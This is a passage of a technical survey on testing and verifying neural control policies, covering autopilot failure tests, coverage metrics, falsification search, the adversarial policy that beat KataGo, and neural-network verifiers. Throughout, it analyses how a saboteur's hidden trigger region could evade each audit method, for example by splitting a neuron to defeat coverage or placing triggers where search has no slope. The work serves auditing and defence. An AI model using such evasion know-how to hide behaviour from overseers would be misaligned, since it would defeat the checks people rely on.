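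In each test, the car had to cross or join the path of an arriving vehicle that had priority and was travelling at the speed limit, v_l. A third vehicle stood still beyond the point where the paths met. The car started at distance x_e from this point with speed v_e, and the other two vehicles were at distances x_a and x_f from it. The car could wait or go. Going was safe if

x_a ≥ TA(x_e, v_e) × v_l  and  x_f ≥ B(VA(x_e, v_e))

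Here TA is the time the accelerating car needs to reach the meeting point, VA is its speed on arrival and B is the distance it needs to brake from that speed. The hardest test a car can pass by going has both distances at their minimum. Increasing either distance makes the test easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe.

Li and colleagues varied the two distances around these minimums in four kinds of scenario. They recorded a transition failure when an autopilot got the change from waiting to going wrong, typically by going when it could not get through before the arriving vehicle. An irrational failure was an unsafe result in a test easier than one the autopilot had passed. Overcaution meant waiting in such a test. A total failure meant failing from a given starting state at every combination of distances, often because the car never moved off. The table gives total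 failures as a percentage of starting states and the other results as percentages of tests.

| Autopilot | Merge with yield sign | Lane change | Intersection with yield signs | Intersection with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | transition 0.8%, overcaution 12.7% | transition 29.4%, irrational 3.9% | transition 55.4% | transition 27.9% |
| Autoware | transition 18.0% | total 4 of 4 | transition 61.2% | transition 16.7% |
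| Carla | transition 9.0% | transition 17.5%, total 2 of 4 | transition 47.5% | total 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | transition 31.5% | transition 10.5% | transition 58.1% | total 4 of 4 |
| InterFuser | transition 5.1%, irrational 1.7% | transition 12.5%, irrational 3.8% | transition 65.5% | transition 6.7% |
| MILE | transition 9.5% | total 2 of 2 | transition 60.3% | transition 16.0%, irrational 7.3% |
| Transfuser | transition 6.8%, irrational 4.2% | total 2 of 2 | transition 71.5% | total 2 of 2 |
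| LMDrive | transition 2.5%, irrational 4.9% | total 2 of 2 | total 2 of 2 | total 2 of 2 |

Five of the eight autopilots, including all four end-to-end systems, had irrational failures. The tests were concentrated near the limit of what a car can do, so the failure percentages are not accident rates. Li and colleagues also don't report how many tests the percentages are based on, so a figure such as 1.7 percent has no margin of error. But even a few such failures show that passing a hard test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. If it did, an auditor working on a grid of 50 × 50 distances would need at most 99 tests to trace the border between passing and failing, and could treat everything on the easy side as passed. Without that guarantee, the auditor has to test all 2,500 combinations, and still doesn't know how the autopilot behaves at distances between the grid points.

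The autopilots also behaved differently when they started in a given state than when they reached it partway through a manoeuvre. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30, and Autoware needed 22 metres more, so a safe stop from 30 does not guarantee a safe stop from 27.5. Seven of the eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when braking, and all eight were when accelerating. In one case, Carla's autopilot crossed an intersection safely, but when Li and colleagues restarted it from a state it had passed through on that run, it accelerated less and hit the arriving vehicle.

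A policy that depends only on the current state could not do this in a repeatable simulation, so these autopilots' actions must depend on something else, such as what happened earlier in the run. As with sequential triggers, a sweep of single observations would miss this behavior, and adding the history to the inputs makes the space much larger.

### Measuring coverage inside the network

Software testers often judge tests by how much of the program's code they run. This measure reveals little about a neural network, because the same few lines of code process every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that a handful of inputs could run all of the code while activating less than 34 percent of the neurons. It proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Aiming for higher neuron coverage produced more varied test inputs.

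*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dozens of variants that other researchers have since proposed. One splits each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, designed for controllers that run continuously, counts neurons that stay active for a set length of time.

High neuron coverage is easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100 percent, and reports finding faulty behavior beyond that point. The 17-neuron network that reproduces the example box shows why. A single observation with all four inputs above their intervals activates 16 of the neurons. The last one, G, is active only in the box and the innermost part of its ramp, so coverage would at least single it out. But a saboteur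 could replace it with two neurons. If S = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄, then

G = σ(S + 1) + σ(3 − S) − 4

A single observation outside the box activates both of these neurons, so one test gives 100 percent neuron coverage. Splitting each neuron's range into sections wouldn't necessarily help, because the ranges come from the training examples. If none of those examples fell in the box, the ranges exclude any outputs that only inputs in the box produce.

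Experiments have mostly failed to show that higher coverage finds more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that significant positive correlations between several coverage measures and the number of faults found were rare. Early research reviewed by Guo and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs, and attributed the success of high-coverage tests to the fact that their generators were designed to find misclassifications. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes a study of two reinforcement learning agents trained to drive a car up a hill, in which high neuron coverage had no link to high reward.

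Some evidence favors coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that coverage-guided methods find fewer defects than gradient-guided ones. But retraining on the inputs found by gradient-guided methods didn't repair the defects found by coverage-guided methods, so the two seem to expose different problems. Guo and colleagues also report better results for surprise coverage, which measures how far the neurons' outputs on a test differ from those on training data. In one comparison of equally large test sets, surprise coverage rose with the share of inputs designed to fool the network, while measures based on neuron outputs alone did not.

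Defenders of coverage have argued that the early measures were too crude. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that those measures correlate poorly with the quality of a test set. They blame the practice of treating neurons separately and reducing their outputs to on or off. Their replacement, NLC, looks at how the outputs in a whole layer vary together. For a layer of m neurons, it is

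NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(oᵢ, oⱼ)|

where oᵢ is the output of neuron i and the covariances are taken over all tests. The total for the network is the sum over its layers. In their experiments it outperformed earlier measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute both the NLC measure and the experiments. If two tests give outputs of 10 and -10 at one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and -5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set 20 times, the lowest score was as much as 10.4 percent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so an auditor can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

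Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers evaluate coverage measures. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good measure should give higher scores to test sets with many inputs that fool the network. Kim and colleagues reply that such a set may expose many faults while leaving most ordinary behavior untested, so a low coverage score could be correct. They recommend comparing measures on a range of real or deliberately inserted faults. In their small trial with 101 altered networks, the original test images exposed 44 of the alterations, and slightly perturbed images, which Yuan and colleagues had ranked as the weaker test set, exposed 46.

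## Searching for failures with an optimizer

A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, unlike a sweep, whose inputs are fixed in advance. If those results show how close each test came to a failure, the search can concentrate on the most dangerous conditions and may need far fewer tests. Engineers call this falsification because the aim is to find a counterexample to a specification, but failing to find one does not prove that the policy meets the specification.

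### Turning a rule into a number

Many falsification tools take rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. For each simulated run, the tool calculates the rule's robustness, ρ. If ρ is positive, the run obeyed the rule. If it is negative, the run broke it. The size of ρ is the margin. A basic condition has the form h ≥ 0, and its robustness is the value of h. Larger rules build on smaller ones:

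- ρ(not A) = −ρ(A)
- ρ(A and B) = the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- ρ(A or B) = the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- ρ(always A) = the smallest ρ(A) in the time window
- ρ(eventually A) = the largest ρ(A) in the time window

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. The search sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, and the tool fills in the values between them, so each test is a list of ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a robustness of about -0.2, so that test is a counterexample to the rule.

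The search therefore has to minimize ρ over everything the tester can vary, such as the starting state, the wind or the behavior of other drivers. The tester runs the simulator with one set of values, computes ρ and uses an optimizer to choose the next set, repeating this until ρ falls below zero. The minimums and maximums in the formula give ρ sharp corners and often many local minima, so most tools use optimizers that don't need derivatives. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a step that raises ρ, which helps it escape a local minimum. Other tools fit a fast approximate model to the results so far and search that model for promising tests.

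### Why the search stalls on the example box

An earlier rule for the example controller was "Never brake fully when the gap is above 0.5 and the closing speed is below 0.3." Suppose the box lies where this rule applies, and count any command below -0.9 as full braking. The rule then requires a gap of at most 0.5, or a closing speed of at least 0.3, or a command of at least -0.9, so for a single observation

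ρ = max(0.5 − gap, closing speed − 0.3, command + 0.9)

Around the box, the command is 0.5 and the first two terms are negative, so ρ is exactly 1.4 up to the edge of the ramp. It starts to fall only on the ramp, and it is below zero in the box.

An optimizer has no slope toward the box to follow until one of its queries lands on the ramp by chance. The ramp and the box together fill about 2.3 parts in ten million of the input space, so hitting either one takes about 4.4 million random queries on average, compared with 6.25 million to hit the box directly. Widening the ramp from 0.001 to 0.1 would make the box about a thousand times easier to find without enlarging it, because about one random query in 4,400 would land on the ramp and the optimizer could follow the slope down from there.

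Elsewhere the slope is misleading. With a gap of 0.3 and a closing speed of 0.4, the controller might correctly brake fully, which gives a ρ of 0.2. This looks much closer to a failure than the value of 1.4 right next to the box, so an optimizer would tend to settle on states where full braking is correct. A saboteur could also shape a trigger region so that gradients don't lead to it.

The rule that defines a failure matters as much as the shape of the box. If the tester counts only collisions, a run could pass through the box and still count as a success, because braking there slows the car by only about one metre per second.

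### Adaptive stress testing

A tester can nearly always make a simulated car crash, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into its lane at the last moment. Such a crash reveals little about the policy. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the likeliest path to a failure. Their method trains an agent that chooses the disturbance x at every time step. A probability model p(x | s) specifies how likely each disturbance is when the simulator is in state s. The agent tries to maximize

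p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

over all runs that end in a failure. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the reward that trains it:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | a fixed bonus, zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
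| Any other time step | log p(x \| s) |

The miss distance measures how close the run came to a failure, so the agent can learn from runs that ended safely. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose wind gusts follow a normal distribution, and two runs of ten steps both end in a crash. One has a single gust of five standard deviations and is otherwise calm, and the other has ten gusts of one standard deviation. Apart from a shared constant, the logarithms add up to -12.5 and -5, so the second run is about 1,800 times as likely.

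Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft, and counted a near mid-air collision as a failure. Parts of the simulator's state were hidden, so their search agent controlled only the seeds of its random number generator. The agent chose seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends more runs on branches that have scored well. In another version, the agent ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed.

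Later researchers replaced the tree search with other methods. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists deep reinforcement learning and Go-Explore, which returns to promising states and explores from there. Sitorus and colleagues applied the approach to ships, with an agent that controls several other vessels and tries to make one collide with the ship under test. An agent that steers at every time step can produce movements no real crew would make, so theirs chooses waypoints, each of which must bring the vessel closer to its destination. They also gave the agent a memory because it observes only part of the simulator's state. The trained agent could test a different version of the collision-avoidance system.

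Favoring likely failures makes sense when estimating risk, but it can work against an audit for hidden behavior. Once the agent has found a fairly likely failure, the reward does not encourage it to search for a rarer one. A saboteur can choose trigger conditions to which the probability model assigns very low probability.

### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

The miss distance is useful only if runs near a failure look different from safe ones. For policies where they don't, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used the policy's training history, which contains many more failures because early versions fail more often. They trained a network on these runs to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the version of the policy. To test the final policy, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the policy from the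 one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until it failed.

In the driving task, each starting condition was a differently shaped racetrack. In the other task, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing from a given pose. The table gives medians for five policies per task.

| Task | What counts as a failure | Runs to find one, random testing | Runs to find one, with the predictor | Reduction |
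|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | falling over | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The time savings were smaller because the predictor took time to train. Including that time, the search was 27 times faster on driving and 61 times faster on the humanoid. Ordinary tests can be misleading. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the humanoid fall even once, testers would have needed more than 300,000 random runs, more than were used to train it.

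The predictor also reduced the number of runs needed to estimate how often a policy fails. Importance sampling requires a rough estimate of where the failures are, which the predictor provided. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 percent confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving runs instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000.

To see why this can work, suppose the failure probability is g(x) × h(v), where g depends on the starting condition x and h on the policy version v. The search only has to rank starting conditions, which requires g but not h. Weaker versions have a larger h, so they fail more often and provide more examples for learning the same g.

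Real policies don't follow this formula exactly, and the method assumes that weaker versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when the final policy's failures look nothing like earlier ones. If the example box appeared only late in training, the predictor would have few examples of it, and it would have none if a saboteur wrote the box's 17 neurons into the finished policy. Rerunning the starting conditions of old failures is even simpler, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoid policies.

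### The adversary that beat KataGo

The clearest case of a search finding a weakness that nobody had described comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and counted each game KataGo lost as a failure. KataGo doesn't control a machine, but its network maps observations to actions, as a control policy does.

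The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the parameters. A newly initialized adversary would lose every game against the full program, so it started against early versions of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Whenever it won often enough, Wang and colleagues moved it to a later version or let KataGo search more positions per move.

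The first adversary beat KataGo without lookahead in 99.9 percent of games by tricking it into passing too early. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program and found a different weakness. The new adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the new adversary took about 14 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

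The weakness concerns large groups of stones that form a ring. The adversary induces KataGo to build a ring around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

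A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others used it to beat several other strong Go programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

This search succeeded for reasons that don't apply to the example box. The adversary could win games against the weaker versions of KataGo, and its network learned even from games it lost, because it was also trained to predict details such as who would control each point on the board. Human players have used the weakness too, which shows that it covers a broad family of positions. A search for an isolated box 0.02 wide has no such series of easier targets.

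In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 percent of games started from positions with the attack under way. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a version trained this way. After further training against such versions, the adversary won 47 percent of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions and their own stronger defense, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack.

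| Defense | KataGo's search steps per move | Games won by a retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |

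The adversary that won 81 percent of its games used less than 5 percent of the computation spent on the defended program. Another adversary found a new weakness in the December 2023 version, which would needlessly give away two stones and so bring a dead enemy group back to life. This adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 search steps. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, but it lost to ring attacks too. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

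Rerunning an old attack on a repaired policy is a weak test. The repaired policies rarely lost to attacks they had trained on, but small variations of those attacks still beat them. A fair test has to train a new attack against the repaired policy.

### Near misses and cheaper test systems

Recent tools for testing vehicles and robots look for other signs that a failure is close. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) starts from simulated drives that ended safely. Its tool, Foresee, projects the paths of the car and nearby road users, ranks the moments when they nearly collided, and cuts out a short scene around each of the riskiest moments. It then varies each scene slightly by swapping one vehicle for another model or changing the steering of the vehicle closest to the car.

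A failure is a collision with a vehicle, a pedestrian or an object such as a pole. Foresee exposed 128.7 percent more failures than choosing moments at random and found them 2.49 times as fast. Compared with SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor, it exposed 38.1 percent more failures and was 1.42 times as fast. Adding it to DriveFuzz, a tool that varies whole driving scenarios, raised the number of failures found by up to 93.9 percent. But a safe drive that passes just outside the example box contains no near miss, so nothing would lead Foresee to examine that moment.

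Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a cheap system, such as a simulator, to decide what to test on an expensive one, such as a real robot. This resembles learning from weaker versions of a policy and carries a similar risk, since failures in the simulator may not occur on the robot. Their estimate of how badly the expensive system will do in a scenario is

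μ = average of (ŷ − βy) over n nearby scenarios + average of βy over k further ones

where y is the cheap system's score and ŷ is a prediction from the expensive tests so far. The weight β depends on how closely the two scores vary together, so an uninformative simulator has little influence. The method also favors scenarios unlike those already tested.

Across four tasks, the optimizer found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and competing methods, though the gain was often smaller. For a four-legged robot, failure meant an average velocity error above 0.7. About 60 percent of 30 tests exposed failures, compared with 50 percent for an earlier method. Errors of at least 1.0 appeared in 20 percent of tests with the optimizer and none with the earlier method. These figures are averages over only two repetitions. In a driving task, failure meant a time-to-collision score below 0.3.

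In a robot-arm task, the score recorded only whether the arm lifted an object. With this flat objective and without its preference for new scenarios, the method did about as well as random sampling, because it depended on the failures that happened to be in its first batch.

Searching for varied failures can also reduce the number found. In a test of car detection in road images, removing the preferences for new scenarios and for variety within each batch raised the share of tests that exposed failures from 24 to 32 percent, but lowered the score for how widely those failures were spread from 0.78 to 0.48. A tool can raise its failure count by finding the same weakness repeatedly, so the count alone is a poor measure for an undirected audit.

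*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) presents CREAD, which divides the search among several software agents. One uses a language model to propose traffic scenes with fog, rain or darkness, which distort the car's estimates of position and speed. A second compares each drive with the same drive without the distortion. A coordinator then chooses which scenes to vary further.

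| Setup | Failures per 100 highway scenarios | Failures per 100 roundabout scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing agent only | 12 | 38 |
| Two agents, no coordinator | 14 | 58 |
| Two agents with coordinator | 52 | 52 |

Gu and colleagues describe the highway failures as scenarios that cause collisions. They also track near misses, lane departures, speeding and perception faults. Coordination helped greatly on the highway but slightly reduced the number of failures found at the roundabout. The car under test followed a fixed set of hand-written rules, so the results don't show how well CREAD finds failures in learned policies.

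### Language models and proofs as guides

A language model can contribute knowledge that an ordinary optimizer lacks. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a model the rule, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of recent tests, and asked it to propose the next test. A test counted as a failure if the simulation had negative robustness. With GPT-5 mini, their tool matched or beat every competing tool on 14 of 21 benchmark rules. On six rules, it found a failure with its first simulation in all ten runs of the tool.

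A smaller model given only numbered inputs and robustness values needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed rule, and failed in one run out of ten. When it was also given the rule and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it needed an average of 1.4, because it could infer from the names that full throttle would make the car go faster.

This advantage disappears when the names don't suggest the failure. On one rule for a neural-network controller, the tool succeeded in only one run out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 38.6 simulations on average. On another rule for the same benchmark, the tool succeeded at once in every run and random sampling never did. The tool also failed in every run on two rules about gear changes, where robustness changes only in steps because gears are whole numbers. FReaK, a competing tool that learns a model of the plant, found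 violations of both rules in all ten runs. The language-model tool was limited to 100 simulations per run, while its competitors were allowed 1,500, and larger language models generally did better. Even so, the names of the example controller's inputs would give no clue to where its box lies.

Mathematical bounds can narrow a search without relying on hints from unsuccessful attempts. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) searches for failures, defined as runs that violate a temporal-logic rule. It groups the possible sequences of control decisions and computes a range that must contain the robustness of every run in a group. If the whole range is above zero, no run in the group can break the rule, so the search skips that group. This cut the time needed to find failures by up to 98.27 percent on control programs for a water tank and a car engine. Those programs had a modest number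 of explicit branches. Applying the method to a learned policy requires bounds on the network's outputs.

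## Formal verification of the network alone

Formal verification tries to prove that a policy obeys a rule for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the task as

h(x) > 0 for every x in C

where C is the set of inputs and h(x) is a number calculated from the network's output, positive when the output is acceptable. If the rule forbids commands of -0.9 or less, h(x) is the command plus 0.9. A verifier is a program that reads the network's weights and tries to settle the question. It reports a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time. A sound verifier never reports a proof when a counterexample exists, and a complete one always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

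Such a proof covers one command at a time. Showing whether the car ever reaches a given input requires a different kind of proof, because that also depends on the plant.

### Bounding a small network by hand

No program can run the network on infinitely many inputs, so verifiers calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output. This range, called an over-approximation, may also contain outputs that never occur. If everything in the range is acceptable, the rule holds.

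Take a network with one input x between -1 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

n₁ = σ(x)

n₂ = σ(x − 0.5)

y = n₁ − n₂

As before, σ(u) = max(0, u). The output y is 0 until x reaches 0, then rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there. The walls of the example controller's box have the same shape. Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds 0.6. The network satisfies this rule, but the verifier has to prove it from the weights.

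The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since x lies between -1 and 1, n₁ lies between 0 and 1. The input to n₂ lies between -1.5 and 0.5, so n₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. This gives an upper bound on y of 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the rule. The bound is loose because it combines n₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with n₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5.

Linear bounds avoid some of this by keeping x in the calculation. If the sum u entering a neuron can range from a negative number p to a positive number q, then

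αu ≤ σ(u) ≤ q(u − p)/(q − p)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes beneath it. In the example, n₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and n₂ is at least α(x − 0.5). With α = 0.5,

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75

This is better, though still above 0.6. The choice of α matters, since α = 0 gives a bound of 1 and α = 1 gives 1.5.

Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof that the rule holds. If x is at most 0, both neurons are off and y = 0. If x is at least 0, n₁ equals x and n₂ is at least x − 0.5, so y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

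| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | -0.5 | 1 |
| Linear bounds | -0.25 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds with one split | 0 | 0.5 |
| True range | 0 | 0.5 |

### Branch and bound

Verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch and bound. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole problem. If they don't settle it, the verifier splits the problem, calculates new bounds for each part and discards every part where the rule provably holds. It continues until no parts remain, which completes the proof, or until it finds a counterexample. It can split on whether a neuron is on or off, or divide the range of an input. Many verifiers run a quick gradient-based search for a counterexample first, because finding one makes the longer calculation unnecessary.

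A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of them, but no known method does so for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each clause, such as "A or B or not C", needs at least one true part. Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For this clause, add a neuron

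σ(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

It gives 0 if the clause has a true part and 1 if it has none. Adding σ(x) − σ(2x − 1) for each variable x excludes values between 0 and 1, because this term is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The sum of all these terms is never negative and reaches zero only at a solution to the puzzle, so proving that the sum is always positive proves that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

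### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for verifying controllers is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 networks from an early prototype. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs, which describe the motion of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder. It computes a score for each of five advisories, "clear of conflict" and four turns, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

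Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It gives each neuron one variable for its summed input and another for its output. During the search for a counterexample, these two variables may temporarily violate the ReLU formula, and Reluplex repairs them one pair at a time. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only when necessary, so it could ignore many of the neurons.

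Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks they checked always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't change the advisory.

The ten properties from that work are now a benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 186 tasks, in which four properties are checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some tasks never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per task, and three tools settled all 186. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47, so the prototype networks violate some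 of the properties. The leading tool needed about two seconds for many of the proofs.

### The 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The table shows how many each tool settled. The last column counts wrong answers, including missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted by counterexample | Incorrect |
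|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

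The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks, or 94 percent. It uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds, improves them by gradient ascent, and combines them with branch and bound. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding tool Claude Code.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but each property covers only small changes to a single image. The proofs leave almost all of the input space unexamined, and a trigger region could lie anywhere in that space. The cersyve benchmark requires proofs over a controller's entire bounded state space, which is closer to what an audit for hidden behavior needs. Its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Three tools settled all 12 of its tasks.

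Another benchmark, based on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, suggests a way to verify controllers that use a camera. Other researchers had earlier joined this controller to a second network, which generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools settled all 60 tasks, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they would miss behavior triggered by a patch that never appears in those images.

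Some verification tasks remain too hard. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained to make verification easier, and it timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5 percent. On one of the six networks, it timed out on 14 percent. The competition included 60 of these properties, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, and α,β-CROWN settled 38.

A saboteur could also make verification harder. One benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose on or off state the bounds can't determine. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 of these tasks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates linear bounds without splitting, settled 43 percent.

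### False proofs

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. But for most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues recall that in 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every task in a benchmark of vision transformers, and that these proofs later turned out to be unsound. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks in that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT's results may be correct, but the competition has no way to confirm them.

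Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on properties known to be false. They trained 26 small image-style and numerical classifiers with planted counterexamples. One part of the training objective made the network misclassify each planted input by a small margin, and the other made it resist attacks everywhere else. The second part reused perturbations from the last 300 rounds of training so that the network kept resisting earlier ones. They attacked each trained network with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples the attacks failed to find. In two networks they examined closely, the counterexamples lay on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 from inputs that the network classified correctly.

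Any proof of one of these 206 properties is false. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
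| PyRAT | 0 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not run on the vision transformers, which had 20 of the counterexamples.

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces patches of an image with their averages. The library computed bounds as if successive patches never overlapped or left gaps, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed this, but agreement between two verifiers is still weak evidence that a proof is correct if they share code. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

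SoundnessBench also shows how well training can hide a small failure region. In the networks with two convolutional layers, no verifier found any of the 34 planted counterexamples within 100 seconds. No verifier falsely claimed to have proved the corresponding properties either, so an auditor would have learned nothing about whether they hold.

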